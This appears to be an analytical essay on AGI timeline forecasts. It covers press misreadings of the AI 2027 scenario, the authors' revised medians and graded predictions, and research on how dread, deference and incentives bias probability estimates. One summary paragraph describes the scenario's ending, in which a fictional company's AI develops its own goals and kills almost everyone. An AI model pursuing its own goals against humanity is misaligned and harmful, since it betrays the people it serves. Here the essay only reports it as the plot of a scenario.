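The study would have to be fairly large. If the true rate is about 40%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 92 independent reports. But reports on the same document tend to resemble each other. If each document drew 10 reports, and differences between documents accounted for a fifth of the variation, the sample would need to be 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, or about 260 reports on 26 documents. That is feasible if enough organisations have published dated planning assumptions. Narrowing the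 margin to 5 points would take about four times as many reports.

An experiment could test what readers conclude from the wording, which coding it would not reveal. The researcher could randomly assign people to read DeepMind's original paragraph, the sentence in Axios or the headline in *Fortune*, and then ask what probability they think the authors give to AGI by 2030. If people who read the original paragraph also answered 70%, better headlines would not solve the problem, and organisations would have to publish their probabilities. She could also ask the authors for their own probabilities, to learn whether readers had been misled about the authors' beliefs or only about the paper.

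## Did the authors of AI 2027 expect AGI in 2027?

Google DeepMind's researchers had not forecast AGI by 2030, so headlines saying they had were wrong. *AI 2027* is harder to judge because Kokotajlo and colleagues did set out to forecast. They published it in April 2025 as a story about the next few years, and wrote in the foreword that "our goal is predictive accuracy".

In the story, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates programming early in 2027, and China steals its best model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and in 2030 its AI, which has developed its own goals, kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months to make its AI safer, and this is just enough.

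AI 2027 reached people who seldom read about AI safety. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It probably did more than any other document to make people associate safety researchers' beliefs with a particular year.

### Why the story is set in 2027

When co-author Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it had an even chance of arriving by then. Both men define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He was persuaded by a new forecasting method in which Lifland and a colleague estimated when AI would master tests of research skill, then added time for whatever the tests left out.

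The authors kept the story in 2027 anyway. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging, wrote at the launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they did so because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo has since added that a later date would not have changed the story's implications, and that they would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 look implausible.

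This is a good enough reason for a planning scenario, where a year either way matters little. It is a weaker reason for a forecast meant to be accurate, since readers assume that a forecaster's date is her most recent estimate. The foreword supports reading AI 2027 as either one. It describes the story as a best guess, but also compares it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing whether or not anyone expects the war.

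Lifland's median at publication was 2031. He told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. These views are consistent because a probability distribution that rises fast and then trails off for decades peaks well before its median. A reader who took the title to mean "AGI will probably have arrived by the end of 2027" misread both men's forecasts, since Kokotajlo's median was about a year later and Lifland's about four years later.

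AI 2027 gave the later medians in a footnote. A paragraph added to the foreword on November 22, 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" said that the authors didn't know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

### The retreat that newspapers reported

A month later the team released a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of AI catastrophe. *The Guardian*'s story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by reporting that an expert "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

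*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors' January 2026 reply, sorts the mistakes into three kinds.

- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. *Inc*'s headline had an expert predicting that AI would end humanity that year, though in the story this happens in 2030 and in only one of the endings.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a different kind of number, the date the new model gives when every uncertain input is set to its median. The *Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
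- The same four newspapers attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo. It came from Lifland's inputs, as a note on the site explained, and Lifland expects AGI later.

The biggest reason the revision looked like a retreat is that people compared the old mode with the new median. Comparing mode with mode, or median with median, gives much smaller changes.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
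|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| The dates in the press | 2027 | 2034, for superintelligence | 7 years |

The statistic, the forecaster and the milestone all change in the last row. A journalist could have correctly reported either that Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI had slipped to 2028, though he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, or that he now gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2030.

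Still, the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened, and the change wasn't trivial. His median went from about three years away in April 2025 to nearly five years away nine months later. He had written in November that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

The three statistics differ even when a forecaster's views stay the same. Suppose AGI needs two stages of work, one after the other, and each will most likely take one year but could take far longer (a gamma distribution with shape 2, whose median is about 1.7 years). The most likely total is three years, and the median total is about 3.7. A modeller who sets each stage to its median gets 3.4 years, and a scenario writer who gives each stage its most likely length gets two. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, which makes that last mistake easy, although they threw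 out the first version and started again, and the date originally came from Kokotajlo's median.

The model's output also differed from what each man believed. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project team wrote that their overall views rest only partly on their modelling. Lifland, for example, expected AI to automate programming about a year and a half later than the model projected from his inputs, and AGI to arrive about a year and a half earlier.

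The team wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied, and denied that anything was wrong.

Nine months later, on October 12, Voss (2026) repeated the mistake in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median in January "from 2027 to 2034". His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030. The article was also out of date, because Kokotajlo had by then shortened his forecasts twice.

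### Both authors' medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published a record of both men's median forecasts for AGI. The April 2026 entries include the change of about a year and a half that the team announced that month.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
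| July 2022 | 2029 | About 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are rough. The 2070 entry is a guess based on the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave on Metaculus to human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 entry, 2030, was his median for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI.

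Kokotajlo's median moved most before 2021, from about 2070 to 2030. Most of the movement since then has been in Lifland's median, which was still near 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. Then AI models did much better than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and GPT-4 followed. The two medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart when *AI 2027* came out.

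Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines during 2025. Lifland's reasons that summer were corrections to the team's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In April 2026 both shortened their timelines. According to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, programming agents had improved faster than they expected. They had assumed that the length of programming task AI can handle doubles every five and a half months, and Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced his requirement for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, he now thought such a system would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. His median forecast for its arrival moved from late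 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

By August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their uncertainty differed much more than their medians did. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

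The AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of the authors had assumed no slowdown while its published notes implied the opposite. Small differences between its older forecasts may therefore reflect different assumptions about government action. Since August, all its dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

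### Scoring the 2025 predictions

AI 2027 gives specific dates and numbers, so anyone can check its predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and estimated in February 2026 that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
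| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June | October |

Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to catch on while programming agents took off. Some scores depend on what progress is compared with. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The overall score also depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by type gives 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse measure.

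The scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after about 32. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, at the end of 2027, and finish after 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months, in mid-2029. AI 2027 gave the earlier dates, but its authors thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

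The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that much of the 65% reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software, the pace was only 17%. One of the authors seems to have replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect practical use, had since overtaken the scenario's. The 17% is also low because the story started from too high a base. The authors had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote it.

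With data up to July, the overall pace rose to about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70–90%. The clearest failed predictions by then were political. The scenario has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026 and rushing to acquire chips, which doesn't seem to have happened. The team called its prediction about public attention to AI its biggest mistake.

### The November 2026 update

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *AI 2027* had predicted that speedup five months later, and in February the scenario had looked least accurate on a very similar measure. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of this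 happening so soon.

They then estimated in several ways when the "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027. Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement proves less than it seems. But all of the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

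They therefore now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, after months of calling that year only the most likely one. Even now, they don't clearly expect AGI itself in 2027, since they gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so it won't have been wrong if the industry pauses and the predicted AI doesn't arrive in 2027. They are urging companies and governments to slow AI down.

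Others moved the same way, though not always as far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called METR's findings a strong reason to expect AI to automate its own research sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, and argued that a good plan must work whether or not it comes then. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative.

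The articles that said the authors were confident in April 2025 that AGI would arrive in 2027 are still wrong, because what the authors have learned since doesn't change what they believed then. The reports that they had pushed their forecast back by seven years now look the least accurate.

### Who is to blame for the misreading?

The title *AI 2027* made the first misunderstanding easy because it gives a subject and a year but no probability. The team chose it after surveying its members. Kokotajlo's favourite was *What 2027 Looks Like*, after his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he had correctly predicted a good deal. He has since said that, of his top three, only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title.

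A story also needs dates, and it is harder to stay detached from a vivid story than from a probability curve. Lifland told AXRP that much of a story's appeal was that it makes the danger feel more real to readers. He said the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might make them look more confident than they were. But both endings share the same 2027, and the story doesn't show readers what 2031 would look like. A note in the foreword would have taken one sentence, and the team didn't add it until more than seven months after publication.

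Reporters and the authors share the blame for the January articles. The authors conceded that comparing the right numbers was "tricky", since they hadn't reported their new most likely year or their old medians very prominently, and a reporter in a hurry would have struggled to find them. But reporters were careless to attribute Lifland's date to Kokotajlo when the website named Lifland. They were also careless to imply that the authors had been sure of 2027, when the authors had stressed their uncertainty several times and Alexander had announced the later median on the day of the launch. The authors can't be blamed for the October article, which ignored a correction that had been public for most of a year.

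The team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. 2040 is the year to which the team wants the world to delay superintelligence, not the mode or median of its forecast. A reader who sees only the two titles could easily conclude that the team has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

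## Does planning for an early date change what people believe?

Newspapers compared the *AI 2027* authors' old most likely year with a new median, and headline writers presented Google DeepMind's planning assumption as a prediction. Planners could make similar mistakes about their own beliefs. A researcher preparing for AGI in 2029 might state a higher probability for that year because being caught unready would be bad, or come to believe the date is likelier for the same reason. If many of her colleagues are also planning for 2029, she might treat their plans as evidence that AGI will arrive then.

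Psychologists and economists have studied all of these possibilities, but the experiments described here concern rain, economic growth and poisoned apples, and none tested people who plan for AI. They can therefore show only that such a shift is possible and roughly how large it tends to be.

### Putting the cost of error into the forecast

A forecaster who would rather warn too often than too seldom can build that preference into her number. Suppose she believes that AGI has a probability p of arriving by the end of 2029, and she reports f. If AGI arrives, her regret is (1 − f)², which is large if she reported a low number. If it doesn't, her regret is f². She minds the first kind of error k times as much as the second, so she expects a loss of

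kp(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

This is smallest when

f/(1 − f) = k × p/(1 − p)

She reports the odds she believes multiplied by k. If k is 1, she reports what she believes. If k is 3, she reports a 15% belief as 35%.

The inflated number does harm when someone uses it to make a decision, because the threshold for preparing already reflects how bad it would be to be unprepared. If the threshold is 10% and the forecaster believes 6%, her organisation should not prepare. With k at 3, she will report 16%, and a director who applies the threshold to that figure will decide to prepare, having counted the harm of being unprepared twice.

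Economists have long been puzzled that professional forecasts of the economy are often wrong in a consistent direction, and some have asked whether this is because errors in one direction have worse consequences than errors in the other. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005), a working paper that a journal published in 2008, examined forecasts of US output growth from a long-running quarterly survey. Of the 108 forecasters who had taken part for at least 20 quarters, 90 had predicted too little growth on average.

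If an overestimate is as bad for a forecaster as an equal underestimate, she has no reason to err so consistently. On that assumption, 29 of the 108 failed a test of rationality that only about five should have failed by chance. When the economists allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance. The difference did not have to be large, since most of their estimates implied that forecasters treated an overestimate of growth as between one and 2.3 times as bad as an equal underestimate. At a ratio of 1.5, near the middle of that range, a forecaster who believed the probability of AGI was 15% would report 21%.

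These results show that unequal costs could explain the bias, not that they did. Elliott and colleagues inferred the costs from the forecasts and had no separate record of what a mistake cost anyone. They also warn that, with so few forecasts per person, their test could easily miss a forecaster who was using information badly. In a much smaller survey that recorded where people worked, the estimated costs were closest to equal for academics. None of the six academics failed the test that assumed equal costs, compared with six of the 15 forecasters from banks. That fits the idea that a forecaster's job affects her forecast, but the survey's 33 people are too few to settle it.

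Rain forecasts look like an even clearer case, since people caught without an umbrella probably complain more than people who carried one for nothing. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States with actual rainfall. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time.

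| Days ahead | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Who set the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 23.2% | 18.0% | People editing computer output |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | People editing computer output |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | Almost always computers alone |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | Almost always computers alone |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | Almost always computers alone |

Bickel and Kim trace the problem to the forecasters' editing software rather than to a fear of angry viewers. Forecasters could not change the probability directly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then adjusted the other numbers just enough to match. It seems to have treated every chance below 30% as equally dry.

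The figures support the mechanical explanation. Forecasts eight days ahead were as inflated as same-day ones, although forecasters rarely adjusted them. Inflation meant to avoid surprise rain would also have affected the middle of the scale. To turn a true 5.5% into a stated 20%, a forecaster would need a k of about 4.3, and with that k it would have rained after only 19% of her 50% forecasts. In fact, same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate. So a bias towards the outcome people most dread being surprised by can have a mechanical cause, and the same could be true of any AI forecast that turns out too early.

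### Do worse outcomes seem more likely?

The forecasters in the formula above know what they believe but report something else. A more worrying possibility is that the stakes change what they believe.

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether the severity of an outcome affects how probable people judge it to be. All participants saw the same three pictures of an orchard, each made up of 2,236 coloured cells that stood for trees, too many to count. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. The proportion of yellow trees was under 5% in one picture, half in another, and over 90% in the third. Some participants read that the bad apples were sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. They then estimated the chance that an apple the farmer's daughter picked at random would be bad.

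People who read that the apples were poisonous gave higher estimates than people who read that they were sour. Judging from the statistics, the average gap was about 5 percentage points among the 73 people in the first experiment, and about 3 points in each of two repeats with 100 and 227 people. Something besides severity also raised the estimates. In the picture where under 5% of the trees were yellow, even people who thought the apples were merely sour put the chance at 13% on average, which fits a common tendency to overestimate small proportions.

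In two experiments left out of the article, about a plane that had no choice but to drop its bomb, Harris had meanwhile found that it made no difference whether the bomb might fall on a crowded city or on empty fields. This suggested that severity matters only when someone can still act on the estimate, since an error has no consequences if nobody will use it. Harris and colleagues tested the idea by telling 192 people that the apples were poisonous. Half also read that the farmer could do nothing more. The others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might hurt his daughter, and had asked for their estimate to help him choose. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, though the groups agreed when nearly all the trees were poisonous.

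Another experiment, with 205 people, concerned debris falling from aircraft at a proposed training site. Severity raised estimates when the Royal Air Force was still choosing the site, and made no clear difference when it had no alternative. The gap between those two results was not itself statistically significant, which weakens the evidence that having a choice mattered.

AI safety planners, like the farmer with the fence, think the outcome would be terrible and that what they do now could change it. If the explanation is right, people who expect a disaster that nobody can prevent should inflate their estimates less than people who think preparation will help. The shift of 3 to 5 points is small, though. It could move a planner from 8% to 12%, which matters if her threshold is 10%, but not from 15% to 60%. Volunteers who read an invented story for three minutes may also behave differently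 from professionals who have worried about a danger for years, and nobody knows in which direction.

*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a 2024 study of weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, found the effect in professionals too. Severity affected how likely they judged an event to be when they issued warnings, and what probabilities they gave when they translated other people's warnings into numbers. Inflation could therefore build up as a forecast passes from one person to the next. If a forecaster and then a reader each multiplied the odds by 1.5, a belief of 15% would become 21% and then 28%.

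The weather forecasters seemed unaware that severity was influencing them, although the questions were not designed to test this well. Participants in an earlier bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese also seem to have believed their own biased estimates. People playing the buyer and seller of a used truck privately wrote down what they thought the other side's limit was. Their estimates were too hopeful, even though the other side would not see them. When the two sides revealed their real limits, several participants stood by their estimates and decided that the other person was lying.

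Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking* (2010), Vosgerau proposed that high stakes agitate people, who then mistake the agitation for a sense that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris failed to reproduce his results in 2016, and their combined analysis favoured no effect. Harris co-wrote the rival explanation, which is based on the consequences of a wrong estimate, so a replication by someone with no stake in either explanation would be more convincing.

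Merely wanting something to happen has much less effect in experiments of this kind. In about 1,300 probability judgments that Bar-Hillel and Budescu collected in 1995, people rated a good outcome as more likely than a neutral one only 30% of the time. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, published in 2017, also reports an experiment that found no sign of such optimism.

Severity may affect how people interpret vague words more than how they interpret pictures. When Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people to turn phrases such as "slight chance" into numbers, they gave some severe medical events higher numbers than mild ones. Harris and colleagues note that the effect was reliable in scenarios including one where the patient still had to decide whether to get a flu jab with life-threatening side effects. It was inconsistent in scenarios where the doctor only announced a risk. A safety researcher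 who reads that AGI by 2030 is "plausible" has to supply her own number and usually has decisions to make, so severity may affect her estimate too.

### Learning from colleagues

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median estimate for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but in the project's history of its forecasts he attributes the change "at least in part" to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he was still discounting such people's views.

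The 2024 change accounts for three of the 29 years by which his median shortened between 2021 and the publication of *AI 2027*. He attributes most of the rest to evidence about AI itself. He attributes the largest single move, from 2050 to 2038, to faster progress than he had expected and perhaps to another forecaster's revised estimate, so what he learned from other people may account for more than three years.

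Learning from colleagues is often sensible, since they may know something, but it risks counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2029 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and would double those odds each time a well-informed colleague told her it was likely. Four colleagues who had reached that view independently should move her to 80%. If three of them were only repeating the fourth, she should move only to 33%.

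A colleague's plan should change a researcher's timeline much less than a colleague's forecast, because the plan shows only that the colleague's probability is above the threshold for preparing. If the threshold is 10%, a researcher who already gives 2029 a 20% chance learns almost nothing from the plans of even ten organisations. But if she treats each plan as a forecast, she will shorten her own timeline, and colleagues who hear her new estimate may shorten theirs, even if nobody has found new evidence about AI.

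Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose estimates Coefficient Giving's newsletter used, tries to guard against this. He explained in a comment on Ord's essay that the probabilities he states publicly are usually closer to his own view than to the view he reaches after deferring to others. He does this to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's numbers until an estimate looks widely supported even though few have examined the evidence. He admits that he can't fully separate the two views, because he formed his own by talking to a wide range of people.

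Greenblatt's deference makes his distribution wider and his median later, while raising the probability he gives to very short timelines. Ord similarly argues that disagreement among well-informed people is a reason for anyone's timeline to be broad. Both are deferring to people who disagree with one another, whereas a researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI by 2030 would narrow her forecast by deferring to them.

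Influence within the AI Futures Project has also moved forecasts later, so its members are not simply talking one another into ever earlier dates. In early 2025, Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline because of Lifland's forecasting method, though he suspected that he found it convincing because a recent slowdown in one kind of AI progress had already shaped his intuitions. That August, the day after talking to Greenblatt about timelines, he said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view and gave an even later median.

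These cases come from people who keep unusually careful records, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Sarma and colleagues think the conditions for it exist across the field. Their RAND report notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors at the same time. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Forecasts that agree may therefore represent fewer independent opinions than they appear to.

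### Forecasts that change the date

Sarma and colleagues also describe how a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and companies invested to keep pace with it because they expected their rivals to. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

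Forecasts of early AGI could hasten it by attracting money and talent to AI companies, or delay it by alarming governments into restricting its development. Neither effect requires anyone to believe something the evidence doesn't support. A forecaster who expects her prediction to attract investment can reasonably allow for that in her estimate, as long as she doesn't treat the investment as independent confirmation that she was right.

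Forecasts can affect when AGI arrives, which makes it harder to judge forecasters by results. If AGI arrives in 2029 partly because investors believed the people who predicted 2029, those people will look better at reading the evidence than they were. If their warnings instead lead governments to slow AI down, they will look biased towards early dates even if their reasoning was sound.

### How to test AI planners

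Researchers could adapt the orchard experiment for staff at safety groups, funders and AI companies. They would give everyone the same evidence about an invented technology, so that nobody could rely on an existing forecast, and ask how likely it is to become dangerous within five years. They would tell half the participants that a funder will use their answers to choose a precaution, and the other half that the funder has already chosen. Higher estimates in the first group would show that planners adjust their probabilities for the consequences of being wrong.

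The researchers could then test whether beliefs or only reports had changed by paying some participants from each group according to a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected reward for stating exactly what they believe. If payment closed the gap between the groups, the participants had been adjusting their answers to be safe, but if the gap remained, the stakes had probably affected their beliefs. The evidence would have to come from a simulation with a known probability so that the researchers could calculate the payments immediately.

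An hour-long experiment can't show how months of planning affect beliefs. To test this, organisations that already divide their staff between short and long timelines could assign some staff by lottery, then privately ask each person for a full set of probabilities before the work begins and again six months later. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups would require about 140 people in each. Few safety organisations are that large, so several would have to take part.

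A cheaper study would test whether people treat their colleagues' plans as evidence of when AGI will arrive. The researchers would ask people for their probability of AGI by 2029, show them one of three statements about a respected organisation, and ask again. The statements would be that the organisation "is planning for AGI by 2029", that it "puts the chance of AGI by 2029 at 15%", and that it expects AGI by then. If the first statement changed people's estimates about as much as the third, they would be treating planning assumptions as forecasts, as the headline writers did.

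## Does the confusion explain why safety researchers seem biased toward early dates?

In the orchard experiments, dread of a bad outcome raised people's estimates by 3 to 5 percentage points, which is far too little to make a sceptic expect AGI by 2029. Critics of AI safety researchers and AI companies suspect a stronger cause. They argue that early dates attract money and attention, and that people come to believe what benefits them. If the critics are right, separating plans from predictions won't clear the field of the charge of bias, because its predictions will be biased too.

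### The charge of motivated reasoning

Critics were making this argument by 2019, when most AI researchers still expected long timelines. One critic pointed to the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won €1.3 billion from the European Union, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure. Leaders who promise large results soon tend to raise more money than cautious ones, whether or not they are right.

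Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build AI, and American researchers cited it when they asked their government for support. When the programme ended without meeting its main goals, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat.

The critic's best point was that outsiders can't check an organisation's claim that AGI will probably come within 20 years if it withholds its reasons on the grounds that publishing them would help someone build AGI sooner. The critic also complained that AI researchers told sceptics to propose a better design before finding fault with existing ones. Anyone who meets that demand ends up describing a route to AGI, so the debate fills with reasons to expect AGI. The critic thought most of the people involved weren't lying but were unknowingly biased in their reasoning.

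Readers replied that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates. Many researchers remembered earlier collapses in AI funding and thought that sceptical forecasts protected the field's reputation. Another reader suggested that dates could look distorted because people gave urgent cases extra weight in planning, which is a rational response to uncertainty. The critic conceded that the essay would have been very different, or would not exist, if the technical case for early AGI had seemed sound. The accusation of bias therefore rested partly on a judgement about the technology. Six years later, a reader who had been sceptical in 2019 wrote that people who promoted AI then had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives.

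A newer version concerns the companies and their investors. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes "deep hype" as overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises now. Deep hype can hold investors' attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which ends in disappointment within a few years. He argues that venture capital firms need such promises because they bet on technologies that don't exist yet, and that the promises make regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

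This fits "AGI will one day transform civilisation" better than it fits "AGI will arrive by 2027", which anyone can check in 2028. A company can sound urgent without ever being clearly wrong by saying that AGI could come within a few years. But Belsunces Gonçalves bases his theory on public statements, so he can show who gains from early dates but not what those people believe. His theory also doesn't explain why safety groups that want AI companies to slow down would share the companies' dates. Those groups have different incentives, though a reader of the 2019 essay pointed out that describing a new technology as dangerous and in need of expert guidance is good advertising for anyone who offers guidance.

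Sarma and colleagues make the most careful version of the charge. They note that forecasters and AI companies share networks and incentives, and that much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies' own researchers, who have reasons to emphasise it. They also cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The programmers' mistake suggests that people who work with AI every day can sincerely overrate it, even when they have no commercial reason to.

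None of this shows that early dates are wrong. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, someone defended listening to AI companies by saying that it is reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. A reader answered that car makers have every reason to exaggerate. The reply was that it would be a mistake to defer to the companies completely or to ignore them completely. That seems right, but it leaves open how much to discount what the companies say.

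### Four explanations and what each predicts

Outsiders may mistake plans for beliefs. Ord gives the most generous version of this explanation in his Forethought essay. He thinks people who promote AI and people who fear it both talk about the next few years because an early arrival would be "big if true", while more conservative voices talk about the most likely years. Both groups can be right, since they may be describing different parts of the same probability distribution.

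Alternatively, safety researchers may really expect AGI early. They may hold that belief because it is useful, as critics charge. People who already expected AGI soon may also be more likely to join the field, since someone who expects it in 2080 has less reason to leave another career. Or safety researchers may have read the evidence better than other people.

| Explanation | When people give probabilities | When their forecasts come due |
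|---|---|---|
| Outsiders mistake plans for beliefs | The gap with other informed groups mostly closes | They do about as well as other groups |
| Motivated belief | The gap remains | They err early, and change little when progress is slow |
| Self-selection | The gap remains, and existed before they joined the field | They could err either way |
| Good reading of the evidence | The gap remains | They do better, and other groups move towards them |

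More than one of these explanations can be true. A field could recruit people who already expect early AGI, and they could turn out to be right, or they could have been right at first and later stopped listening to contrary evidence. Only the confusion explanation predicts that the gap closes when people state probabilities, so it is the easiest to test.

Selection can also make forecasts later. One forum commenter argued that funders hire capable generalists who trust broad economic arguments and therefore give too little weight to technical reasons for expecting AI soon. Another commenter, who favoured short timelines, thought the community's dates were as late as they were because people copied one another's estimates.

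### What people say when asked for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

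There seems to be no comparable survey of AI safety researchers, so the comparison has to use individuals who publish their probabilities.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
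| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if this happens before 2100 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
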